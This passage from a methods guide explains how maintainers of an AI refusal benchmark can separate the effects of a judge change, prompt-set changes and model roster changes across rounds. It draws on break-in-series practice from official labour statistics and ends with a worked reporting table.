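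The anchors' uncertainty adds little to the width of this interval. Suppose the new judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, each estimated from 200 anchors. Correcting for its errors increases the fall from 5 points to 5.9. The standard error is 1.59 points if the error rates are known exactly and 1.60 if the anchors' uncertainty is included. In the earlier example, where different judges labelled the two rounds, the anchors contributed about half the variance. Relabelling round 1 with the new judge therefore saves a lot of human labelling, provided that the judge is equally accurate on both rounds.

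The parts add up to the total in every resample, but the endpoints of their intervals do not add up to the endpoints of the total's interval, because errors in different parts partly cancel. A part can also be clearly different from zero when the total is not. In the intensive-care example, the 2.1-point part had a standard error of 0.7 points, while the total gap of 3.5 points had a standard error of 2.3.

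### What to run first on a small budget

The most useful checks are often the cheapest. The table shows their cost for a benchmark of 30 models, assuming SpeechMap's costs per model of $9.91 for the old judge, $0.66 for the new one and roughly $20 for everything else.

| Priority | Step | Approximate cost | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recalculate stored results for common prompts and shared models | Nothing | Prompts and roster |
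| 2 | New judge relabels the whole previous round | $20 | Judge |
| 3 | Old judge labels a tenth of the new round | $30 | The judge's part in the other order |
| 4 | Run five outgoing models under the new round's conditions | $103 | Successors from changed conditions |
| 5 | Run two unchanged open-weight models a second time, on another day | $41 | Chance and hosting |
| 6 | People label 400 responses | About seven hours, at a minute each | Which judge is right |

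If the old judge or an outgoing model has a retirement date, the maintainers should run any step that needs it before then, even if that step is low on the list. They can relabel stored responses later.

If only $50 is available, steps 2 and 3 fill all four cells of the table of rounds and judges, though the last cell is only an estimate because it uses a tenth of the responses. The old judge's sample should include responses from every model. In the worked example, the next purchase should be a rerun of A, because replacing A with D accounts for the largest part of the change. If A still refuses about 42% of the common prompts, changed conditions can't explain why D refuses only 10%.

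Step 4 works best when the maintainers run old and new models in the same week. Official statisticians often run an old and a new survey side by side for this reason, but the timing can go wrong. According to the *Methodological summary on the breaks in time series exercise* for Croatia's labour force survey, the statisticians planned a parallel run for the first quarter of 2020 but moved it to the second after Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, worried that the first might be unsuitable. The pandemic then disrupted the labour market and the data collection.

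### Marking a break in series

Official statisticians have long experience changing measures that people expect to stay the same. Van den Brakel, of Statistics Netherlands, writes that comparability over time is a major reason to leave a survey unchanged for as long as possible, but that it must eventually be redesigned.

The EU's labour force survey went through such a change in 2021, when new rules altered how it classifies people as employed or unemployed. Eurostat's *EU labour force survey* (2022) reports that countries with a break in their series could send either corrected figures for 2009 to 2020 or factors for Eurostat to apply to the old ones. Ten of the 31 countries listed had no break to correct.

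Eurostat publishes the corrected series in its current tables and keeps the original figures in separate tables, with "h" for "historical" added to their codes. In most countries, its monthly unemployment series begin earlier than the corrections, so a dated flag marks where the definition changes, such as January 2003 for France. But Eurostat overwrote the old monthly figures and provides them only on request. A benchmark should keep its old rates public so that readers who saved one can find out where it came from.

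The Dutch central bank, DNB, also publishes some of its tables both with and without breaks. The causes it lists for these breaks are similar to those in benchmarks. They include changes in which banks report, which resemble changes in the roster of models, and moves of items from one category to another.

Adjusting older refusal rates with a correction factor is riskier than relabelling the responses with the new judge. The Netherlands sent Eurostat additive factors, while Slovakia sent multiplicative ones. In the worked example, the new judge raised round 1's refusal rate from 30% to 35%, an increase of 5 percentage points, or one sixth. For an older round with a published rate of 6%, adding 5 points gives 11%, but increasing the rate by a sixth gives 7%. Only the new judge's labels on that older round could show whether either figure is right.

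On a chart, the maintainers should leave a gap in the line at the break and flag the first round after it with a note on what changed. If they have relabelled the old responses, they can draw a second, continuous line for the linked series. If they don't have any overlap, they should keep the gap.

### What to publish

Adjusted figures are most useful when the raw ones are next to them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update reports scores on a health benchmark with and without a correction for answer length, because long answers can earn higher scores. GPT-5.6 Sol beats GPT-5.5 Instant by 3.6 points with the correction and by 1.2 without it, so readers can see that two-thirds of the 3.6-point lead depends on the correction.

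Maintainers should also report how many of the judge's verdicts their software could not read. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and measured accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points. But their program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first verdict and didn't count how often this happened, so they can't say how much of the gain came from the debate. On a refusal benchmark, silently counting unreadable verdicts as non-refusals would make the refusal rate too low.

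An accurate headline for the worked example would be "Refusals fell by about 5 points in the two models tested in both rounds. The published average fell by 10, mainly because model D replaced model A." The table below gives the supporting details, assuming that the new judge changed 135 of the 1,500 labels in round 1. The linked series starts from round 1's relabelled rate.

| Item | Entry for the worked example |
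|---|---|
| Raw series | 30%, then 20% |
| Linked series | 35%, then 30% (new judge; change in B and C on common prompts) |
| Matched-panel change | −5 points; 95% interval −7.6 to −2.4 |
| Successors | A to D: −32 points on common prompts |
| Parts of the raw change | Judge +5, prompts −1, A replaced by D −10.67, changes in B and C −3.33 |
| Parts with the judge switched last | Judge +3, prompts −1, A replaced by D −10, changes in B and C −2 |
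| Judge | Full version names of both judges, their instructions and the dates of use |
| Prompts | Version numbers of both sets; 400 common, 100 retired, 100 new |
| Labels changed by the new judge | 135 of 1,500 (9%): 105 became refusals, 30 stopped being refusals |
| Largest shifts by model | B +6, C +5, A +4 points |
| Missing results | Unreadable verdicts, empty responses and filter blocks, with the rule for each |
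| Basis of the intervals | Resampled prompts and anchors; they apply to these models and not to the market |
| Break in series | At round 2: new judge, 100 prompts replaced. Round 1 relabelled; earlier rounds not comparable |
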